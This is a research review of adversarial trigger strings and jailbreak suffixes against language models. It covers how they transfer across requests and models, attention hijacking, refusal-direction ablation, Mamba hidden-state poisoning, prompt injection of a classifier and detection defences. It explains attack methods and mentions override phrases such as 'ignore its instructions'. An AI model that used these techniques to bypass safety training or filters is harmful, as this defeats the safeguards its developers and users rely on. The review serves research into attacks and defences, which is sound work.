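Trigger strings seem to carry over to new requests more easily than to new models. Meade and colleagues took strings built on fine-tuned models and tried them on 25 new requests from the same collection. On all four models for which they give details, the strings did better on the new requests than on the old ones. The strings also worked on requests for hate speech and questions about controversial subjects, which the search had not included. All the requests were short and similar in style, though, so these strings might do worse in a long conversation.

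Wertheizer and colleagues took strings built for one request and attached them to unrelated requests on Mistral. The strings worked 51.3% of the time, and those from searches that had barely lowered the loss did about as well as the rest. The researchers concluded that successful strings share something that doesn't depend on the request. But the same pattern would appear if Mistral tended to answer these requests when almost any text followed them. A comparison with arbitrary strings of the same length would help test this.

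*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) does make that comparison, but on a different kind of system. A developer gives Jev, a commercial model, a document and a question, such as whether the document is about computer science. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing a reply. The document and the question go into separate fields, and an outsider can change only the document.

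Familiar tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests. The researchers then tried an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. In each round, the search made 64 variants of its best suffixes by swapping, adding or deleting words, and kept the 16 that most raised the probability of the wrong answer. The suffixes were at most 32 tokens long and couldn't contain words that named the subject of the question.

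On average, suffixes built on ten documents from a dataset changed the answer for 43% of that dataset's unseen documents, while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 3% on one dataset to 67% on another. One suffix, built on scientific papers, also changed 90–100% of the answers on five other datasets with different questions, including whether a news story was about sport and whether a patent was about chemistry.

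The suffixes worked across a remarkable range of tasks, but they only had to change the answer in one direction. The search always pushed Jev from "yes" towards "no", so a suffix that made "no" more likely regardless of the question would transfer to every task. The suffixes also didn't have to overcome a refusal, and they aren't clearly meaningless to a human reader. Liu and colleagues' program mostly edited whole words, although it could also insert random characters, and one suffix was written as a reviewer's note. The results show how general a short text can be within one model, but they are weaker evidence about gibberish.

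### How many strings it takes to break a group of models

An attacker doesn't need one string that works everywhere. A handful may do, provided that each breaks several models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, therefore counted how many different inputs it takes to break a whole group. For a group of $M$ models, their measure is

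$$\frac{1}{M} \min |V|$$

where $V$ is a set of inputs that together break a chosen share of the group, and $|V|$ is the number of inputs in it. If one string breaks all eight models in a group, the value is 1/8. If every model needs its own string, the value is 1.

Finding the minimum number of strings would mean trying every possible set. The researchers instead searched for one string that would break all the models, set aside the models it broke, and repeated the search on the rest. Their count is an upper bound on the minimum, since a better search might find a smaller set.

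Developers often train a model on text that a stronger "teacher" model wrote, a practice called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested what happens when several models learn from the same teacher. They trained one group of six models and another of eight on text from DeepSeek-R1, and then on text from a Claude Opus model. The table shows the average number of strings per harmful request needed to break every model in the group.

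| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 text | After Claude Opus text as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

A group also becomes easier to break if each model in it gets weaker. The researchers looked at this in a third group, of ten small models, where training on DeepSeek-R1 text lowered the average model's own resistance by 5.3% and the group measure (for breaking 85% of the group) by 15.0%. The larger drop in the group measure suggests that the models' weaknesses had come to overlap, although the two measures needn't move in proportion.

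The effect was clearer with images. The team took 20 varied networks that read handwritten digits and trained them all on labels from one teacher network. Fewer distinct distortions were then enough to fool most of the group, even though each network was about as hard to fool as before.

In these experiments the attacker had full access to every model and built new strings for every request, so the counts are much more favourable to the attacker than they would be if the attacker had built strings on one model and tried them blind on another. The counts are still relevant to the earlier calculation with 100 strings, because an attacker's successes are less independent when models share a teacher. An attacker who breaks one such model is more likely to break others.

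### Why gibberish is easy to catch

A working trigger string still stands out, because a developer can measure how improbable a message is under the model before letting the model answer. Suppose the average loss per token is 3 for ordinary English (a probability of about 5%) and 10 for gibberish (about one in 22,000). Over 20 tokens, the total loss differs by 140, so the gibberish is more than $10^{60}$ times less probable than ordinary text of the same length.

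The filter has to measure loss over short stretches of text, because in a message of 1,000 tokens, the 20 trigger tokens would raise the average loss only from 3 to 3.14. The filter will also block some innocent messages, because serial numbers, fragments of code and badly garbled typing are improbable too.

A developer can also exploit the strings' fragility by altering each message slightly before the model reads it. Suppose that a small random edit disables a string 70% of the time, and that the developer makes five edited copies of each message and follows the majority of the model's replies. If the edits act independently, the string still works about 16% of the time. It may work more often in practice, because Cherepanova and Zou measured the fragility of strings that had to produce an exact sentence, and merely preventing a refusal is easier.

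Attackers can respond by searching for more probable strings. BEAST draws its candidates from next tokens to which the model assigns a high probability, and AutoDAN produces fluent prose. However, a string that reads more like ordinary language is less of a meaningless trigger.

Attacks in ordinary language may work better than meaningless strings. Hofer and colleagues also had GPT-5 write deceptive instructions for the agent, such as a false notice from an administrator, and revise them after each failure. On Qwen3-4B, these instructions succeeded 45.2% of the time when written to cover many tasks, compared with 24.1% for GCG. A filter that flags improbable text would be unlikely to stop them.

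### Failed transfer and a model's own strings

It is tempting to call a model safe when other models' strings bounce off it. A larger table in *AnchorRep* shows why that is a mistake. It gives the success rates of GCG strings from 19 models, including those built on the target itself. (These rates differ somewhat from the ones above for Mistral and Llama 3.)

| Target model | Strings from other models | Its own strings |
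|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0–1% | 23% |
| Qwen | 0–12% | 54% |
| Yi-6B | 7–28% | 67% |
| Mistral | 19–38% | 69% |
| NeuralChat | 60–82% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 0–1% | 1% |

A search run directly on Llama 2 found strings that worked on nearly a quarter of the requests, even though Llama 2 looks as safe as Llama 3 when tested only with strings transferred from other models. Transfer tests can miss such strings because they only try existing ones, which were optimized to lower another model's loss.

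Strings made for other models worked on NeuralChat about as well as strings made for it. NeuralChat could be exceptionally susceptible to trigger strings, or it may just seldom refuse requests. The table only gives rates with a string attached, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Even Llama 3, which resisted the strings optimised on it, may have trigger strings of its own, since the searches stopped after 500 steps. Meade and colleagues likewise say that strings that transfer to preference-optimised models may exist even though GCG doesn't reliably find them. Resistance to gibberish also doesn't imply resistance to other attacks. Llama 3 answered half of the harmful requests when another program rephrased them in ordinary language.

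## What the strings do inside the model

Success rates measure only how often a string works. To find out how a few fragments of gibberish can prevent a refusal, researchers who have a model's weights can record every number the model computes between reading a request and choosing the first word of its reply. They can also change some of those numbers to see whether the refusal comes back.

### From the string to the first word

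Most language models are Transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers called its embedding, and every layer adds to those numbers. The values at any stage are the token's activations. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which gives each earlier token a weight and copies in information from it in proportion to that weight. The rest comes from a component that works on each token separately, so attention is the only way one token can affect another.

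A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a string placed after a request can't change the activations of the request's own tokens. The model chooses the first word of its reply from the activations of the last token in the prompt. In a chat, that token belongs to the template, the fixed markers that follow the user's message. The string can change the first word only by changing the information that the template tokens receive through attention.

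In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested which later tokens the strings act through. They took 1,000 successful attacks with GCG strings on Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and blocked attention from the string to one later group of tokens at a time, in every layer. Nearly all the attacks failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens, but only a few failed when they blocked the path to the opening words of the reply.

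The researchers tested whether the string works only by making the model begin its reply with a word like "Sure". They wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves and blocked the path to the template again. For most strings, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the string must do more than produce the opening words.

Unsurprisingly, an attack fails when the template tokens, the last few before the reply, can't attend to the string. The reverse test is more informative. The researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied the attention output at those few tokens from each successful run into the matching failed one. They left the rest of the failed prompt unchanged, including its ineffective string. In most cases, the model then answered the request.

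### How much comes from the string

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of the information arriving at the last template token comes from the string. Let $Y$ be the total attention output at that token in some layer, and $Y_S$ the part that comes from a group of tokens $S$. The dominance of $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and $\|Y\|$ is the length of $Y$. Suppose the string contributes $(3, 1)$ and everything else contributes $(1, -1)$, for a total of $(4, 0)$. The string's dominance is $12/16$, or 0.75, and the dominance of everything else is 0.25. The scores always add up to 1.

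The researchers attached several kinds of text to 30 harmful requests, including random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and hand-written commands to comply. The GCG strings had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any of these. The researchers also followed a single request through the model's layers. The request's own contribution began to fade after the seventh layer, and the string dominated after the fifteenth.

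Strings that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. Among 350 strings for Gemma2, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.55 in the twentieth layer (a correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the strings in the same order). Among 100 strings for Qwen2.5, another small model, the highest correlation in any layer was 0.62. These moderate correlations leave much of the difference between strings unexplained. But the pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a result of the model agreeing to the request.

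They then altered GCG so that it also rewarded strings for drawing attention from the template tokens. The average share of requests on which a string worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5.

One defence weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template, cutting each to a tenth of its strength. This didn't require identifying which tokens belonged to the string. On a set of attacks chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that attention to the string helps cause the effect. It is weaker evidence that the defence is reliable, because a new search on the altered model might find strings that still work.

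*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects these results to the known tendency of Transformers to give certain tokens, such as punctuation and the marker at the start of a text, far more attention than others. Tokens in adversarial strings tend to become such "sinks". Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. This may partly explain why so many of Cherepanova and Zou's strings stopped working without their punctuation.

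### The refusal direction

Dominance measures how much of the information comes from the string, but not what that information does. For refusals, the best-known account comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

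$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers computed one for every layer and template token, and kept the one that gave them the most control over refusals. To erase it from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to a length of 1. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before this change and answered many of them after it. Adding $r$ had the opposite effect, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

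Erasing this one direction from Qwen 7B produced harmful answers to 79.2% of a standard set of requests, close to the 79.5% for GCG strings built separately for each request. On Llama 2 7B, erasing it produced harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the developer's usual instructions in place and 79.9% without them. So something besides the refusal direction prevented harmful answers when the instructions were present.

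Arditi and colleagues also examined a single trigger string on their smallest model. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the trigger string, and with a random string of the same length. The activations had a large component along the refusal direction when the requests were run alone or with the random string. With the trigger string, this component fell to about the level of harmless requests.

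They then looked at attention heads, the parallel attention units within a layer, and picked the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the harmful request. With the trigger string attached, they drew on the string instead and contributed much less to refusal. This fits what Ben-Tov and colleagues later found with many more strings. Arditi and colleagues warned that their analysis covered only one string and one model.

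Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model can't do the task, and found that they differed. Yet pushing a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all the directions share, while other features shape the style of each kind of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. The direction Arditi and colleagues found is probably one of several that can do so.

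### Why a string works on one request and not another

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first is the component along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 4. A string adds $(-3, 4)$ to the activation of any request it follows.

| Request | Without the string | With the string | Result with the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | (3, 6) | answered |
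| B | (9, 1) | (6, 5) | refused |
| C | (5, −6) | (2, −2) | answered |

The model refuses all three requests without the string. With it, A and C cross the threshold, but B starts too far away.

Ball and colleagues measured these quantities in their four models. Refusal connectivity is their term for a request's starting position along the refusal direction, which is 6, 9 and 5 for the three requests above. The suffix push is how far the string moves the activation back along that direction, and the orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation at right angles to that direction. In the example, these are 3 and 4. Real models have no sharp threshold, and the same string moves the activations of different requests by different amounts, so the researchers estimated how each quantity changes the odds of success. For each model, they used 990,000 pairs, each made up of a request and a string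 built for a different request.

The table converts their estimates into odds multipliers. Each one is the number the odds are multiplied by when one quantity rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, and the other two stay at their averages.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
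| Suffix push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

If a string has a 2% chance of working, one standard deviation more push raises that chance to about 43% on Llama 2, but only to about 6% on Llama 3.2. Push mattered most on every model except Vicuna, where the request's starting position mattered more. A larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two.

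A string built for one request can fail on a request with a similar meaning and still work on a less similar one. In the invented example, cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, is 0.98 between A and B and 0.36 between A and C. Yet a string that works on A also works on C and fails on B, because its success depends on each request's distance to the threshold.

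Ball and colleagues found that similarity had a mostly small effect. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success when they computed it from the model's own activations, and at most 0.6% when they used a separate program that compares sentences by meaning. The three geometric quantities and their interactions explained between 19% and 69%. Much of the remaining variation came from some requests that many strings could break and some strings that broke many requests.

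The large effect of push is less impressive than it looks. Ball and colleagues measured push in activations just before the reply began, using the same request and string whose outcome they wanted to predict. By then the outcome may have been nearly determined, so push could be as much an early sign of refusal or compliance as a cause of it.

Their interventions had much smaller effects. Changing GCG to reward push raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but the two strongest settings lowered it. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.45% to 2.65% (29 to 53 successes in 2,000 trials). When they reworded requests to change the requests' starting positions, the correlation with success had the expected sign but was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

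### Whether the model still registers the harm

A string could prevent a refusal either by making a request look harmless to the model or by stopping the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) supports the first explanation. It reports that effective jailbreaks (inputs that get round safety training) noticeably weaken the model's internal signs that a request is harmful. A correction computed from one class of jailbreak also worked against other classes that were quite different in meaning, which suggests that the classes share a mechanism.

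Other results support the second. *Minionese* describes 2025 experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the template tokens. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, 2026) also reports features of harmful content that survive attacks. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, and they acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger.

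Some of this disagreement may come from researchers examining activations at different token positions. A string can't change the activations of a request that comes before it, so any sign of harm in those activations remains, even if little of it reaches the template tokens. A developer could perhaps use a separate check to detect that sign and refuse the request.

### Which models and strings this explains

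The experiments on trigger strings used open models, mostly with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat them on commercial models, so these studies don't show whether a current GPT or Claude model refuses in the same way. A commercial product may also check messages with a separate filter, which would still work if a string suppressed the refusal inside the main model.

The studies also don't explain every kind of trigger string. Suppressing a refusal isn't enough to make a model recite a particular headline, and GPT-2 had no trained refusals to suppress when a string made it produce racist text.

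In these cases too, the strings may work partly by drawing attention away from the rest of the input. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) gives an example in which LLaMA-7b had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Two added words received the largest attention weights, and the model gave the answer the attackers wanted. This is only one example, and it includes no test of whether the attention caused the answer.

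### Overwriting the memory of a Mamba model

Strings can also do damage that has nothing to do with refusals. Mamba, a design from 2023, replaces attention with a running state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates after every token. Stripped to one number, the update is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state after token $t$, $x_t$ is the new input, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the token. If $a_t$ is close to 1, the model keeps most of what it had stored. If six tokens in a row each have an $a_t$ of 0.1, only a millionth of the earlier state remains. A Transformer can still look back at a request after a string has drawn most of its attention, but Mamba can't recover what it has overwritten.

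Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, searched for strings that erase the effect of earlier text on a model's state. They built six-token strings, most of which look like nonsense, by trying 1,000 random tokens at each step and keeping the best. With the most effective string, the state in the model's first block (its equivalent of a layer) was almost the same whether or not a text had come before the string, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

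To test whether the model forgot anything, the researchers gave it the abstract of a scientific paper, then a trigger, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first one. Even without a trigger, Mamba-2.8b answered only 61.5% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Five of seven triggers written in ordinary English lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. SmolLM3-3B, a Transformer of similar size, stayed at or near a perfect score with all seven.

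A stronger search produced strings optimised to overwrite the first block, but they mostly did less damage than the English triggers. The researchers found that the size of the activations in the 29th block had a correlation of −0.97 with the model's score. When they searched for strings that made those activations as large as possible, the best nonsense string reduced accuracy to about 56%, compared with 60–64% without a trigger, depending on the wording of the prompt. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the block is the cause, because a new string changes many other activations. To test it, they would have to keep the input fixed and change only that block.

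Mamba-2.8b had no safety training, so the forgetting can't be a failure of that training. The mathematics of the running state is a good reason to attribute the forgetting to the architecture, but the experiments support this less firmly for nonsense strings than for English ones, because the main comparison with Transformers used the English triggers. One optimised string contained the special token that marks the end of a text. With this string, Mamba's accuracy fell to chance, but so did that of Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer trained on the same data, so Le Mercier and colleagues don't attribute the string's effect to the running state alone.

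Many newer designs combine Mamba blocks with attention. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, answered almost every question correctly despite the English triggers, perhaps because its attention layers could recover what the Mamba blocks had lost. It was less robust when the researchers hid a competing instruction in its input. Jamba followed that instruction 49% of the time when the instruction appeared alone and 74% of the time when misleading text came first. The same text raised the rate from 40% to 51% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lowered it from 27% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter one. But the text included a plain command to ignore earlier instructions, so the experiment can't separate memory loss from obedience to that command.

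## Whether the strings are meaningless to the model

A string that overwrites a Mamba model's memory doesn't have to mean anything to the model, just as a slammed door can make someone lose count without telling them anything. The strings that make a chatbot answer a harmful request might work in a similar way. They might also be instructions of a kind, in a form that people can't read. Someone who calls such a string meaningless could be making any of three claims:

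- The string means nothing to a human reader.
- The string carries no content that the model uses, where content is anything that ordinary language could also convey, such as a topic, a fact or an instruction.
- The string's effect has nothing to do with whatever content it carries.

Anyone can check the first claim by looking at the string, but the other two need experiments. One of those two can also be true when the other is false. For example, a string could contain a fragment about cooking that steers the answer towards food, while a different part of the string stops the model from refusing. The string would then carry content, but that content wouldn't explain why the model didn't refuse.

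### Bugs or features in images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raised a version of this question about images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that when a network mislabels a faintly altered photograph, the alteration contains real information about the wrong label, in the form of "non-robust features". These patterns help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs, but people can't make sense of them and a small change can destroy them. Suppose that photographs of cats tend to contain a certain faint texture. A network that uses the texture will label ordinary photographs more accurately, but an attacker can make it label a dog as a cat by adding the texture to the dog's picture.

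*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that tested the idea by training networks on images whose labels looked wrong. Researchers slightly altered each photograph in a collection so that an existing network would misclassify it, then labeled it with the class that network chose. For example, they labeled a photograph of a dog "cat" if the altered version made the network see a cat. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful from them.

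The new networks did well on ordinary photographs, according to the summary in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The researchers tried two versions. In one, they picked the new labels at random, so only the faint patterns could predict them. In the other, the visible shapes also predicted the new labels, but misleadingly. For example, if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from shapes will call real dogs cats in the final test. Networks still learned the faint patterns.

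The researchers also removed the non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on what was left were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The results may explain why adversarial images transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint patterns, so an attacker who adds one of those patterns can fool both.

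This shows that adversarial alterations can contain useful features, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some are bugs, because they exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing any pattern that occurs in the data. So adversarial images may not all work the same way, and the same could be true of trigger strings.

### Gibberish that models can answer questions from

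Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They rewrote ordinary sentences as strings that look like noise, then tested whether models could still use the information in them.

To rewrite a sentence $S$, they searched for a string $x$ from which models would reconstruct $S$ when asked to translate it into natural language. In symbols, they looked for the $x$ that maximizes

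$$\sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

where $M$ runs over the models used in the search and $t$ over the wordings of the task. The search worked much like GCG and used two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. It started from the words of $S$ in a random order with exclamation marks scattered among them.

The researchers put the rewritten text in front of a plainly worded question. One set of 100 texts stated facts about invented companies and people, so that a model couldn't answer from what it had learned in training. Another contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. For comparison, they also tried the original texts and the shuffled texts that the search started from. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

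| Questions and models | Original text | Shuffled text | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic, the two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

GPT-4o, one of the five other models, was not used in the search but answered 88% of the questions about invented facts and 53% of the arithmetic problems from gibberish. Two models without chat training solved 38% and 42% of the arithmetic problems when given eight worked examples in plain English, so the ability doesn't depend on being tuned to handle messy requests.

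The arithmetic problems are a better test than the questions about invented facts. The researchers graded those questions by looking for keywords, and a model can find a company's name in shuffled text without understanding the text, which is probably why shuffled text did so well there. An arithmetic problem also requires the model to know which number goes with which thing. On those problems, the other models did twice as well with the gibberish as with the shuffled text, so the search had restored some of the information that shuffling destroyed.

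The rewritten texts are still partly readable, and are closer to badly damaged English than to a private code. One problem is about a girl who collects seven starfish with five arms each and one sea star with fourteen. The gibberish version still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, among scraps of computer code and foreign words, so a patient reader could guess at the problem. When Duan and colleagues kept the original tokens out of the search, the results were much worse, which they list as a limitation.

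They did try to rule out the simplest explanation, that the models rely only on the surviving keywords. They kept the 70% of each problem's tokens that most influenced the model and mixed in random ones. Four models then solved between 16% and 28% of the problems, compared with between 41% and 75% for the gibberish. But this test was harder than it sounds, because the tokens kept from the starfish problem didn't include the number fourteen, so neither a person nor a model could have worked out the answer.

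### Training on gibberish

Duan and colleagues also ran a text experiment similar to the one with mislabelled images. They took 1,000 instructions with well-written answers, rewrote the instructions as gibberish and left the answers alone. They then fine-tuned three models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on the readable instructions. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o chose the gibberish-trained models' replies 49.7% of the time on average, which is practically a tie.

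The models could also tie if the instructions hardly mattered, since they had all learned from the same good answers. So the researchers trained more models with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions. The table gives the scores on MixEval, a broad set of questions with known answers.

| Model | Readable instructions | Gibberish | No instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
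| Llama 3 8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

Leaving out the instructions altogether lowered the two smaller models' performance by only two to four percentage points, so their results could provide little evidence that the gibberish conveyed anything. The largest model's results are stronger evidence, because its performance fell by almost 13 points without instructions but only about one point with gibberish.

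Models can also get better at using these strings. After training on gibberish arithmetic problems, four models solved an average of 31.8% of new gibberish problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable versions. Since training on some strings helped with others, the strings must have something in common beyond the words they share with ordinary English.

### How a model might recover the content

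Duan and colleagues' account has two steps. First, the model filters out most of the noise. When they removed one token at a time and measured the change in the model's final activations, tokens from the original text generally had a larger effect than tokens the search had added. Second, the model infers how the remaining words are related, partly from the question. A question about the total number of arms, for example, narrows down what a jumble of numbers and sea creatures could be about.

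The evidence for the second step is weaker. A model's activations for the gibberish and for the original text became more alike as the model processed the question, but both versions ended in the same question, so some of the convergence would probably have happened anyway. Converting activations from inside the model back into words also produced some phrases in a more natural order than in the input, but the paper shows this only for a few examples.

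The search selected these strings for preserving a text's content, not for overcoming a refusal, so it isn't surprising that they preserved some of it. The experiments show that a string people can't read can still have meaning for a model, but not what a search would find if its only aim were to make a chatbot say "Sure".

### Garbled prompts with readable twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 of a model's replies to an ordinary prompt, then searched for another prompt, judging candidates only by how probable they made those replies. They called the garbled prompts they found "evil twins" of the originals.

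They measured how far a twin $p$ falls short of the original prompt $p^*$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\right]$$

The formula averages over replies $r$ that the model gives to the original prompt. The result is zero if each reply is equally probable after either prompt. One original prompt was a request to describe how stars form, and its garbled twin scored 4.4. GPT-4, which had seen the same 100 replies, suggested a fluent question about what leads to new stars, which scored 16.3. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that a typical reply was about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

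The comparison favours the twins, because the search optimized this measure, while GPT-4 was only asked to guess the prompt. The best twins also came from searches that started with GPT-4's suggestion. These beat the suggestion for 92 of 100 prompts, while searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat it only about half the time. The twin about stars still contains the words "of stars".

The twins often worked on other models too. The researchers built 100 of them using Vicuna 7B, gave them to various models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply faithfully answered the original prompt. It gave the top mark to 71 replies from Vicuna, 62 from GPT-4, 75 from Gemini Pro and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. This would be hard to explain if the twins depended only on quirks in Vicuna's weights.

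### What each token contributes

Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word, and this generally changed the twins' effects more than it changed those of the original prompts. Even the odd tokens therefore seemed to matter, although the team had expected a few recognisable words to drive a twin's effect and the rest to be padding.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the question more closely, with different results. They used GCG to find ten-token strings that would make a model write a particular continuation, on average about eight tokens long. Their main analysis covered 208 strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model without safety training, and they repeated the main experiments on five others. They sorted the tokens into four kinds:

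- Some tokens do nothing. In 73% of the strings, the researchers could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. The search has to fill all ten places, whether or not it needs them.
- The last token matters most. They could almost never delete or replace it, and it usually leads naturally into the first word of the continuation, as it would in ordinary text.
- Keywords are loosely related to the continuation, and only a few similar words can replace them. "Irish" could stand in for "Ireland", for example.
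- Fillers have to be there, but a large number of unrelated tokens would do equally well.

Fillers may explain part of the disagreement with Melamed and colleagues. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements for each token instead of one placeholder. Most replacements changed the continuation a lot, but 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Someone who tried only one replacement would usually conclude that the token was essential.

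Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a way that made sense. One string made the model describe something as the largest city in Arizona. Replacing "Phoenix" in the string with "Toronto" made the model write "Canada" instead of "Arizona", which is good evidence that it used the content of that token. This example isn't typical, because only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with about half by chance.

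The order of the tokens in the strings still matters. Shuffling them almost completely destroyed the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place. Shuffling ordinary text had the same effect, and ordinary text resembled the strings in other ways too. The researchers could remove 61% of the tokens from ordinary English passages without changing what the model wrote next, often leaving something like a telegram. On this view, a search takes advantage of how loosely a model's predictions depend on grammar in general, rather than discovering a secret language.

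One reason for caution is that the researchers kept only strings that produced the exact continuation within 50 rounds of search, which may favour continuations with obvious keywords. Another is that the four people who judged which tokens looked important were the paper's own authors, and they could see the continuation. Similar outputs also don't prove similar processing. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Kervadec and others, in which machine-made prompts often took a different path through a model's activations than comparable natural text did.

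Garbled words can also resemble real ones in ways that are easy to miss. Melamed and colleagues describe a made-up phrase that led DALL-E 2, an image generator, to produce pictures of birds. The philosopher Raphaël Millière pointed out that its two words look like the Latin names of the bird families Apodidae and Ploceidae. So whether a string means anything to people may depend on who reads it.

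### Topics and styles in attack strings

These studies mostly used harmless prompts and continuations. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) looked for meaning in an actual attack, the string that made GPT-2 write racist text. They averaged the model's final-layer activations over variants of the string and over each of several groups of sentences, then measured the distance between the string's average and each group's. The string was close to racist sentences, both those the search had used as targets and others, and further from positive sentences about the same racial groups and from sentences on other subjects.

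The string's last word names a racial group, so a reader can partly see what the string is about. When the researchers substituted the name of another group, the offensive output changed to match. When they substituted 100 random English words, only five led to offensive output. They also tried all 24 orders of the string's four words. Six produced coherent racist text, and five of those ended with the group's name. The last word again seems to have supplied much of the content, although this part of the study concerns a single string.

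Two further strings show the limits of that content. One came from a search for text against vaccination, the other from a search for text claiming that the Earth is flat. Each lay close to sentences on both sides of its argument, and the model sometimes defended vaccines or a round Earth. The strings seem to have conveyed a topic but not reliably a position on it. GPT-2 had no refusals to overcome, so supplying a topic was much of what a string had to do.

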